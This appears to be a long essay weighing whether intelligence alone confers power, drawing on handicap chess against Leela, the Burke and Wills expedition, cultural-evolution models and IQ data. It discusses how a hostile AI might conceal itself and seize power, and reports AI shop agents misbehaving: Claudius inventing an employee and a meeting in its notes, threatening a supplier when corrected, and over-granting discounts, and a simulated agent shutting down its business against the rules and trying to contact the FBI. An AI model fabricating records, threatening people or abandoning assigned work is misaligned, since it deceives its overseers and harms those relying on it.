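The search still assumed near-perfect replies, and this produced an odd effect. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how often Leela won without its queen against a fixed opponent, using the ordinary search and a new one:

| Visits per move | Ordinary search | New search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

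With the ordinary search, giving Leela more time eventually made it play worse. A deeper search finds the refutation of every trap, so the program stops setting traps, even ones the opponent might have fallen for.

Joshi's search treats the two sides differently. It looks for Leela's own moves in the usual way. For each of the opponent's turns, it searches normally for a small number of visits and then freezes the result, so that

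chance of exploring reply a = visits to a before the freeze ÷ all visits before the freeze

If six of the first ten visits went to the best reply, three to a weaker one and one to a blunder, the search keeps those proportions even after thousands of visits. Leela can therefore search further ahead while still allowing for its opponent's mistakes. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 Elo points against people online.

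titotal won about 90 percent of games against Stockfish playing without a queen, but would probably lose most games to Leela with the same handicap, because Leela exploits mistakes better. The Leela volunteers estimated that their program without a queen played at a Lichess level of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit, even before the new search. titotal's Lichess rating was 1600 in rapid games, which last about a quarter of an hour. The Elo formula predicts that a player with that rating would score 9 percent against even the bottom of Leela's range. The two programs are about equally good at ordinary chess, so the difference comes from how each plays when it is behind.

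### Classical games without a rook

Most handicap games online are fast, which favours the program. In a stricter test on 29 November 2025, 19 players faced Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem. Each player had 90 minutes per game, plus 30 seconds per move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Leela replied at the speed of a fast online game and played up to 12 opponents at once on a single home computer.

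In 31 of the games, Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives its performance rating as 2321, which follows from the formula:

points = 18 + 8 × ½ = 22 out of 31

s ÷ (1 − s) = 22 ÷ 9 = 2.44

performance rating = 2166 + 400 × log10(2.44) = 2166 + 155 = 2321

This is about the standard for a FIDE Master, the title below International Master. Because there were only 31 games, Leela's true level could plausibly be anywhere from about 2220 to 2460. Its opponents may also have been stronger than their ratings, because 12 of the 17 people who played with an extra rook were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

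Leela did better against stronger opponents, with a performance rating of 2417 in its 17 games against titled players. One reason is that it is configured for an opponent good enough to score 50 percent, so it often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

Leela kept the position complicated and slowly reduced the deficit until a serious error by its opponent made the game close, then usually won through the opponent's further small errors. People who lost had rarely given up the extra rook in one move. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score out of 100, based on how close their moves come to what Stockfish would play. Nobody who scored below 97 won a game with the extra rook, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92. This pattern is partly built in, because a mistake that loses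 the game also lowers the score, and there were only five human wins. Even so, an extra rook left much less room for error than players had assumed for decades. The five winners simplified into endgames where the extra material decided the result.

### How much time is worth

With the same handicap, the program looks far stronger in blitz, where players typically have three minutes each plus two seconds per move. In 59 rook-odds games, nearly all at this speed, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The grandmasters' average rating was 2714, so the formula gives Leela a performance rating of 2909. That is nearly 600 points above the Jerusalem figure, although Leela moved quickly in both cases. Human blitz is usually about 500 points weaker in quality than human classical chess.

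The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, lost a blitz match 14–2 to the chess program LeelaKnightOdds in May 2025, despite having an extra knight. Players from the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring only 4 percent in 80 earlier games without winning any, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* by Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the handicap programs on his home computer. Kaufman thought that ten minutes plus five seconds per move would make a roughly even match. Nakamura then played a blitz match with an extra rook instead and lost 9.5–4.5. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman writes that he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

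Joel Benjamin, a much lower-rated grandmaster, did better with an hour on the clock. In January 2025, aged 60 and rated 2473, he beat Leela 4.5–3.5 with an extra knight. He won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which VnExpress describes as a long-standing weakness of chess programs. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a forum discussion in which Kaufman says that Leela took only about a second per move at first, and about a second and a half after the third game.

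In a March 2026 handicap challenge, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela. Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight, which put the human six points of material ahead. With three minutes per player and no added time, Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games. Kaufman then added one second per move. Several grandmasters and nine International Masters played at this speed, but only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize. He lost on the first day but finished with a total score of 20–14. The next best was Felix Xie, an International Master, who scored 25–32.

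*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that Leela often aimed for blocked positions in which the human could make progress only by giving material back, and that beating it took more than 70 moves on average. Xiong said that his many one-minute games against the version with no queen had helped him, so humans can also learn to exploit an opponent's habits. Kaufman's next challenge, which opened on 21 March, removed both of Leela's knights.

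Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves nothing because people make silly errors at that speed, and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman replied that strong players won't play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He also estimated that a strong grandmaster in these blitz games plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with half an hour, which would make blitz a valid test against a weaker opponent. He expected the program's performance to be several hundred points lower in long games, as it was in Jerusalem.

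### An exchange rate that moves

The Leela volunteers estimate that, with plenty of time on the clock, the program can play on even terms without a rook against an International Master rated about 2400, or without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. If its full strength is 3600, starting without a knight lowers its rating by about 1,000 points, and starting without a rook lowers it by about 1,200. These differences are approximate because human and computer ratings are based on games against different groups of opponents.

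After the first missing piece, losing more material lowers a program's effective rating by less. The volunteers' rule of thumb for comparing handicaps online is about 70 Elo points for each point of material, so a missing queen would lower the rating by only about 420 points more than a missing knight. One explanation is that most of a program's lead over people is more than it needs to win. A person loses virtually every game to a program rated 3000, so another 600 points can't show up in the score until the program gives up material. The vast majority of games between top programs are draws, according to Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, so at equal material, extra skill also eventually stops producing wins.

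Material is also worth more to players who know how to use it. titotal quotes an estimate by Kaufman of how much stronger a player must be to give away a knight and still have an even game:

| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player's rating | Value of a knight |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

He thinks a knight is worth perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds, because both players will probably lose several pieces by accident anyway. When the weaker player is an International Master, he puts it at about 1,000. So skill and resources don't just add together, because an extra knight helps little unless the player can avoid losing it and turn it into a win.

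This makes titotal's results look even stranger. At titotal's level, a knight is worth about 300 points on Kaufman's scale, yet the missing rook apparently lowered Stockfish's performance by more than 1,800. Part of the discrepancy comes from applying the Elo formula beyond its reliable range, but part must come from Stockfish's failure to use its skill once it was behind. Treating the experiment as a measure of what intelligence can do would set the limit much too low.

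Others had made similar estimates from weaker evidence. According to Joshi, even the top programs before 2023 couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 in handicap chess. Komodo Dragon, an earlier program, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters who had an extra knight. With the same handicap, Leela's specialised network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the program at about 1800 in rapid games when it played without a queen. By late 2025, a person needed to be nearly an International Master to break even against it in blitz.

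Some of the online figures probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs Lichess results by handicap and rating, suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. People may also play worse than they could because they match Leela's speed. On the other hand, Leela was trained using a model of human players in general, so a version that studied one opponent's past games might find more mistakes to exploit.

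However good a chess program becomes, there must be a limit to how much material its skill can replace at a given speed and against a given opponent. A reader of that article who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games tried Leela without its knights and bishops, and won within about ten games. When the program has only a queen, two rooks and some pawns, even a near-beginner can check most of its threats one by one. Nobody has found the largest handicap that the best possible program could overcome.

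### Chess and real conflict

In some respects, chess makes intelligence look more valuable than it would be in a real conflict. Leela knows the rules exactly and can see the whole board, so it can calculate the consequences of a move without collecting any evidence. A general can't calculate whether a bridge will hold or an officer will obey, and thinking harder about such questions helps only if there is relevant data. Leela has also had a lot of practice at exactly this contest. By December 2025 its handicap versions had played more than a million games on Lichess. They could play again after every loss, whereas an AI system trying to seize power might get only one attempt.

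titotal adds that the imbalance could be far larger than a queen. If people discovered a hostile system early, they could turn the world's armies against it while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. They could also use a less intelligent but more controllable AI system against it. The handicap matches rule out this last kind of help. A player with an extra rook who could consult Stockfish would be almost certain to beat Leela, but the organisers count that as cheating.

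Other features of chess also limit how much intelligence helps. A player can't gain new pieces except by getting a pawn across the board. Outside chess, a person with good judgement and little money can earn more, make friends or invent something, so a small start matters less over time. Chess pieces also can't change sides. titotal acknowledges that secrecy, new technology and betrayal, among other things, favour the more intelligent side outside chess. Chess players also take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait for each reply, whereas in a war it could act a thousand times before the other side responded.

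Secrecy may be the most important difference from chess, where Leela's opponents know that the game has started and can see every move. One reader of titotal's argument objected that noticing deception is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a hostile system would not reveal itself when it was weakest. If so, whether the system is discovered early, as titotal's scenario requires, depends partly on skill. But a system that has to look harmless can't openly gather the resources it lacks.

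These differences have opposing effects, and chess can't show their net effect, so Elo figures from chess can't be applied to a conflict between people and machines. The chess results also depend on a huge gap in skill, and a human-level system would have no such advantage to make up for missing resources. By Kaufman's scale, a player rated 1800 who played without a knight against an equally skilled opponent would perform at about 1400 and score about 9 percent. To do better, a system in that position would have to do things the rules of chess don't allow, such as finding allies or delaying the contest until it had more resources.

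## Why equally intelligent people differ in what they can do

People can lack something decisive without realising it, such as a local cooking method or the trust of their neighbours. In 1861, a group of well-equipped explorers in the Australian desert lacked both, and most of them died.

### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

The Victorian Exploring Expedition left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. It was one of the most expensive expeditions in the country's history, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, reached the far north the following February with William John Wills, John King and Charles Gray. Gray died on the way back. The other three returned to their depot at Cooper Creek, in the desert, about nine hours after the support party had given up and left. They tried to reach a police station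 about 240 kilometres away, but turned back for lack of water and had to live off the land.

The Yandruwandha people lived by the creek even in droughts. Its waterholes were full of fish, which they caught at night in fine nets of plant fibre. The explorers spent weeks beside the same water and were often given fish, but never worked out how to catch them, as Henrich and McElreath recount in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003).

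The explorers Burke, Wills and King came to depend on nardoo, a small fern that leaves hard, pea-shaped spore cases on the dried mud. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The men had eaten nardoo cakes made by the Yandruwandha, but hadn't seen the early stages of preparation and didn't know which plant the nardoo came from. Philip Clarke, in a chapter reprinted in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), quotes Wills's journal entry for 10 May, when he went looking for a nardoo tree. A week later, King noticed that the spore cases were lying all around them. The men took a pounding stone from an empty shelter and spent much of June pounding and eating nardoo. It satisfied their hunger, but they grew weaker, and Burke and Wills died around the end of the month.

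Besides pounding nardoo, the Yandruwandha roasted the spore cases, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the enzyme less harmful, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* The explorers were already exhausted and malnourished, so nardoo may not have been the only cause of death, but it almost certainly made their condition worse.

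They probably couldn't have worked out the answer by thinking alone. Nobody in 1861 knew about vitamins, the Yandruwandha were visibly healthy on the same food, and the explorers had many other possible reasons to feel weak after walking across a continent. By mid-June, Wills wondered whether eating less nardoo would help. It was a good guess, but he had only two weeks to live and no other reliable food to compare it with.

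The Yandruwandha didn't know about thiaminase either. A group can discover a safe recipe without knowing why it works, by keeping the steps that seem to help. The BBC article makes the same point about cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Partial processing removes the bitter taste and the risk of immediate poisoning, so a clever cook who judged each step by taste would stop too early. The remaining cyanide can slowly paralyze the legs. South American peoples who have eaten cassava for thousands of years scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, leave the solids for two days and then bake them. They say this is their custom and don't mention cyanide.

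The explorers could have asked for help, but Burke had driven the Yandruwandha away by having King fire a gun. After the other two died, King joined a Yandruwandha band. The women gave him nardoo every day, and in return he shot birds and treated a woman's sore arm. He was still alive when a relief party arrived in September, though he never fully recovered. King survived because other people fed him, and nothing suggests that he was more intelligent than Wills.

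Two other members of the expedition, a trooper named Lyons and a saddler named McPherson, had a similar escape after getting lost while carrying messages to Burke. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them with local people and went for help. When the expedition's doctor reached the men, they were baking nardoo cakes, and had lived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day. The comparison with Burke and Wills is imperfect, because Lyons and McPherson hadn't just crossed a continent. But Clarke concludes that a guide like Dick would have greatly improved the chances of Burke's party.

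### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues argue that human success depends much more on know-how accumulated over generations than on individual intelligence. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich, in *Cultural Evolution* (2015), ask readers to imagine 20 people and 20 capuchin monkeys dropped into a central African forest without equipment. They expect more monkeys than people to be alive after six months. They also cite several real expeditions that ended badly, including Franklin's in the Arctic. Every member of that expedition died in a region that local people had inhabited for almost a thousand years.

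These stories are memorable because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often clever outsiders fail. Experiments give better evidence. Chudek and colleagues cite one in which healthy, well-educated adults tried to copy a type of stone tool that human ancestors made more than a million years ago. They had a finished example and as much time as they wanted, but couldn't match expert work. In another experiment, described by the BBC, people adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll down a slope faster, and each person passed their best result to the next. Later participants did much better than earlier ones but showed no better understanding of why some wheels were faster.

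Copying alone doesn't explain human success, though. Henrich and McElreath describe a model by Alan Rogers in which some individuals learn by trial and error, which takes more effort, and others copy. Copiers do well while they are rare, because most of the people they copy have recently tested what works. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy one another's outdated habits, until copying leaves them no better off than trial and error would. The population is then no better off than if nobody copied. Copying does make the population better off if it also makes individual learning more efficient, or if each generation can build on what the last one knew and develop techniques that nobody could discover in a lifetime.

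### How a population can lose a skill

Accumulated know-how can also be lost. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich tried to explain why Europeans found such simple technology in Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Europeans recorded about 24 kinds of tool there, while people on the mainland had almost all of those and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools after that.

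Henrich assumes that Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else but had fewer people to learn from. In his model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average skill then changes by

Δz̄ = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where

- z̄ is the average skill, and Δz̄ is its change from one generation to the next
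- N is the number of people who learn the skill and can be copied
- α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy
- β is how widely learners' results vary
- 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the shape of the distribution Henrich uses, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results.

Variation helps because the next generation copies only the best result. A larger population helps because it has more chances to produce an exceptional one. Setting the change to zero gives the population size below which the skill declines:

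N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Mesoudi's *Model 9*, a programming tutorial that recreates Henrich's results, sets β to 1 and compares a simpler skill, with α = 7, to a harder one, with α = 9. Suppose the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 800, one of Henrich's estimates for Tasmania. Henrich gets 800 by starting from about 4,000 inhabitants, leaving out children and older people, and assuming that men and women learned different crafts.

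| | Simpler skill | Harder skill |
|---|---|---|
| Learners needed to maintain it | about 616 | about 4,550 |
| Chance that a given learner surpasses the person copied | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Change per generation with 5,000 learners | +2.09 | +0.09 |
| Change per generation with 800 learners | +0.26 | −1.74 |

With 5,000 learners, the chance that at least one person in a generation surpasses the previous best at the harder skill is 46 percent. With 800, the chance is 9 percent, and the skill declines even though nobody has become less intelligent. The simpler skill still improves, but more slowly. This matches Henrich's reading of the Tasmanian evidence, in which stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

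Learning ability also matters a great deal in this model. Reducing α from 9 to 7 lowers the required population by a factor of 7.4, so better learners can maintain the same skill with a much smaller group. But nobody has measured α and β for a real fishhook or canoe. The model shows that a shrinking population could lose skills, but determining whether a particular population did requires other evidence.

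### Do larger populations have better tools?

Other researchers have explained the Tasmanian toolkit as a sensible response to the island's conditions. Grease may protect skin from the weather better than clothing does, for example, and seals may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich replies that such explanations would have to cover every missing tool at once. He points to Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where people in a similar but colder climate used nets, bows, fishing spears and sewn clothing. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The population there was at least twice Tasmania's.

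Critics also dispute that Tasmanians lost much. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites an archaeological review which found that the lost bone tools were simple and that Tasmanians later made more complex things, including clothes and canoes. Some archaeologists doubt that Tasmanians ever fished, because the fish bones at one important site may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on fishing, since never developing it would be just as puzzling. But that changes the claim, because a model of skill loss only applies to skills that people once had. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a reply to Henrich's defence of his work, argues that such models contradict the data on hunter-gatherers.

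Comparisons of other societies give mixed results. In 2010, Kline and Boyd compared toolkits across Oceania and found support for the idea that larger populations have more complex technology. An earlier test by Collard and colleagues, which included groups from North America, Africa and Australia, had found no such support. Kline and Boyd attributed the conflicting results to contact between groups, which lets a small population learn from its neighbours. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) points out that Kline and Boyd's sample was half the size of Collard's and came from a single region. It also reports that, among small-scale farmers and herders, larger populations had more tools and more tool parts, even after allowing for the risk of food shortages.

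Among hunter-gatherers, environmental risk may affect toolkits more than population size does. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study by Collard and colleagues, who found that North American groups in riskier environments tended to have richer toolkits, perhaps because specialised tools protect people against a bad season. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) notes that population size may predict toolkits better in food-producing societies than among hunter-gatherers. Even where the correlation between population and toolkits is solid, the direction of causation is unclear, since better tools can also feed more people.

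The 2019 study tested the idea directly with paper planes. Participants learned from one, two or four earlier participants. Those with more people to copy had access to better planes, but only the groups that copied one person improved over generations, and by about as much as people working alone. Studying several designs may have overloaded participants' memory. The result casts doubt on the model's assumption that learners can reliably find and copy the best example. However, it may not apply to groups of thousands or to the hardest skills, since most adults can improve a paper plane without help.

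So the link between population size and technology is uncertain, especially for Tasmania. But the more basic claim, that people rely on knowledge they could not have worked out alone, doesn't depend on that link. The experience of Burke's party supports it, whatever happened to Tasmanian bone tools.

### A Stone Age genius and an average American

Grace applies this argument to AI risk. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in the United States today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of people who lived between Alice's time and his. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other systems that let huge numbers of strangers work together. Grace concludes that we should not expect a machine merely as intelligent as a person to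 achieve much more than Alice would, unless it also has access to what Bob has.

Knowledge, tools and institutions all differ in this comparison, so it can't show how much each contributes. It does show that a modern person's intelligence does little to explain their power. Common introductions to AI risk say that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent machine would therefore dominate humans. If human dominance comes largely from a shared stock of knowledge, that argument needs another step.

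Grace makes a related point about inventions. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, worked on it. If the work amounted to 300,000 person-years, a single mind as productive as a thousand people would need three centuries to do it alone. This arithmetic is crude, because some projects depend on a few exceptional people, and Grace allows that a single mind could get far ahead in a field where few people work. But being slightly more intelligent than any individual human is not enough reason to expect a system to invent better weapons than a whole society.

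A mind twice as clever as anyone else also wouldn't own technology twice as good. It would earn more, so it could buy more of the technology available to everyone else. An AI system normally wouldn't have even this advantage, because the income from its work goes to its owner.

### What is not written down

Grace's best guess, though, is that AI systems can extract more from humanity's stock of information than people can. A language model is trained on far more text than any person has read, so Alice would not be a good comparison for such a system. That text includes the explanation that Burke and Wills lacked, since scientists had published the link between nardoo and vitamin B1 by 1994.

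Grace names several kinds of knowledge that written records leave out, however. People pick up habits and customs by living among others, and learn from someone who shows them what to do. Objects also carry information. A factory's owner benefits from the decisions of the people who designed it, even if they never wrote down their reasons.

The written record on nardoo can mislead. Wills kept a careful journal, but a reader who relied on it would learn that people pound nardoo and eat it, and doing roughly that killed Wills. Later accounts differ. The BBC describes roasting the spore cases first. An 1894 account quoted by Clarke has people pounding them, mixing the flour with water and baking the dough in ashes. Welch, a member of the relief party, describes people adding water during the grinding and eating the paste raw. The National Museum of Australia says that Burke and Wills ate the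 plants raw, though the journal describes weeks of pounding. A system that had read all of this would know that preparation matters but might still not know which steps are essential, which people who made nardoo every day could have shown it.

An AI system could learn some of this the way people do, by watching, asking and practising, if people let it. Once it had learned a skill, it could pass that skill on perfectly. In Henrich's model, exact copying means that α and β are both zero, so the skill never declines, however few copies there are. But the skill never improves through copying either, because there are no lucky variations to select. Improvement would have to come from other sources, such as new training or experiments.

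### Intelligence and success within one society

People in the same society share much of their knowledge, so differences in intelligence should be easier to see. Grace thinks these differences still matter less than many people assume. She cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ, and notes that elected representatives appear to be only slightly more intelligent than the people they represent.

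IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, is 15. A score of 130 is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98 percent of people score. Grace's figures imply a gain of about $3,000 to $9,250 per standard deviation, which is useful but far too little to let someone take control of a town.

A small difference in averages can still hide a large difference in chances. Suppose that one person in a thousand holds political office, and that officeholders score half a standard deviation higher than everyone else on average, with the same spread. These numbers are invented, but the consequences follow from the shape of the bell curve:

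| IQ | Officeholders per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| 70 | 3 |
| 85 | 5 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 115 | 15 |
| 130 | 24 |
| 145 | 40 |

Someone with an IQ of 130 would be more than seven times as likely to hold office as someone with an IQ of 70. But if you picked one officeholder and one other person at random, the officeholder would have the higher score only 64 percent of the time. Of every 10,000 people with an IQ of 145, just 40 would hold office. Intelligence could therefore be a real advantage even though most highly intelligent people have no power, so Grace's remark that Mensa, the high-IQ society, isn't a major force in the world is weaker evidence against that advantage than it seems.

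Comparisons among successful people can also make intelligence look less important than it is. If a profession admits only people with high scores, its members differ less in intelligence than the public does, and the remaining differences in their success must come mostly from other things. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the correlation between intelligence and success is ρ in the whole population, and a group selected for intelligence has a spread of scores u times as large, the correlation within that group is

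r = uρ ÷ √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 with intelligence in the population falls to 0.28 in a group with half the usual spread of intelligence. Someone who studied only that group would conclude that intelligence hardly matters, even though it affected who got in.

People also choose their careers. Physicists may lack political power partly because few of them seek it, so their absence from government is weak evidence about how they would fare if they did. Grace observes that writers and comedians more often become rich and famous through cognitive skill than scientists do, but this is similarly weak evidence, because fame is part of a comedian's job and many scientists never wanted it.

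Income and office are also imperfect measures of power. But even a strong correlation between intelligence and power among people would not apply directly to a machine, because intelligent people usually have other things that help them, such as legal rights, a body, and colleagues who know how to judge their character.

### Authority, trust and groups

Patel argues that extreme power comes mainly from authority and trust. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and the government gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel thinks people have learned to imagine power as a reward for strategic reasoning from games such as Go and Diplomacy, which were designed to test it. AI companies mostly train their systems for valuable tasks such as programming, and Patel sees little reason to expect those skills to bring political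 power. He doesn't deny that a machine could have a politician's skills and ambitions.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more to groups than to individuals. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well it does. More intelligent societies save more and cooperate better, and each person benefits from the abilities of the others. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to win through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outwit everyone.

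The two correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because averages are less affected by luck. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.3 with income among individuals, everything else is independent luck, and nobody benefits from anyone else's intelligence. Across groups of 1,000 people whose average scores have a spread of 0.3 standard deviations, the correlation between average intelligence and average income would rise to about 0.95, because luck mostly cancels out within each group. To show that people benefit from one another's intelligence, a researcher would have to find that an extra IQ point goes with a larger gain in income between nations than between individuals. Even then, wealth might be the cause, since richer countries can afford better schools and nutrition, which can raise test scores.

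Patel's examples show that inventors don't always profit from their inventions. But one reader replied that intelligence can still help a lot in gaining power, even if power doesn't go to the most intelligent people. Charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks matter too, and the reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reply is sound. Intelligence could have helped Stalin even if he wasn't the cleverest person in the Soviet Union, and in the invented example above, half a standard deviation was enough to produce a large difference in the chances of holding office.

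Another reader pointed out to Patel that the skills needed for power are usually divided among different people. A brilliant physicist may understand little about politics, and a politician may not know what physics makes possible. A single AI system could understand both, which would remove one reason technical ability and power rarely go together in people, although social understanding is not the same as having people's trust.

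People can also give a machine authority before it has earned any. A company that lets an AI system set prices, order stock and pay suppliers gives it some power immediately, and can take that power away just as quickly.

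## AI agents that run a shop

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put one of them in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, but the losses later mostly stopped. Other agents have since run a boutique, a café and 15 online businesses. The best models now make a healthy profit in a simulated version of the job, but most of the real businesses with published accounts have not yet made one.

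### The first month of Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Its manager, nicknamed Claudius, was an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, change prices, and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history wouldn't fit into its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesalers. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published instructions leave the starting balance blank.

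Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it was bad at pricing. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online. Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, and selling a large batch at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

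Customers also persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and free goods. It gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. When someone questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the discounts came from the same tendency to please that can lead models trained on human ratings to flatter users.

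Claudius also made things up. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 31 March it reported a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent Anthropic's security team a series of emails. It returned to normal only after noticing that it was 1 April. It then recorded in its notes an imaginary meeting in which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

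### What made the shop profitable

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a much better business. Anthropic had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records of customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, was the chief executive, who set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

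Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the rules over the same months, and many customers had grown tired of haggling, so its accounts can't show how much each change contributed. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the changes that helped most. They raised prices and lengthened promised waits, but made both more realistic. This suggests that the older model could have achieved a good part of the gain with the new rules, though nobody ran it with them.

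The chief executive, Seymour, probably didn't help. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop loses the whole price with each of those. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, so they had much the same blind spots. Clothius was more useful, apparently because it had a separate job.

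Both agents also remained easy to mislead. An engineer proposed locking in a price for January's onions, and they were ready to agree until another employee mentioned a 1958 law against onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

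Wall Street Journal reporters, who were new to the experiment, did more damage when Anthropic let them test a vending machine that also had an AI chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the machine ruined the business by spending its $1,000 on purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A shop's profit therefore depends on both its manager and how hard its customers try to exploit it.

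### A simulated year

A model's contribution is easier to isolate when every model has the same tools and customers. Andon Labs had already built a simulation that provides this. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes a vending machine business in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run uses more than 20 million tokens.

ZDNet Korea's *AI에 자판기 맡겼더니 인간보다 185만원 더 벌어…어떻게?* gives the results of five runs per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, and o3-mini with $907. A human who played for five hours finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended at $476, and even the best models had runs in which they sold nothing.

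Most collapses began with a small misunderstanding. The agent thought a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, told a sub-agent to restock the machine, and got an error message. A person would probably check the delivery date. *BYOB*, an essay on AI benchmarks, describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, which the simulation doesn't allow, and then complained that the daily fees were unauthorised. In one run, Claude tried to contact the FBI. o3-mini failed to use its tools properly for about 1,300 messages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro believed it was almost bankrupt when it had enough money.

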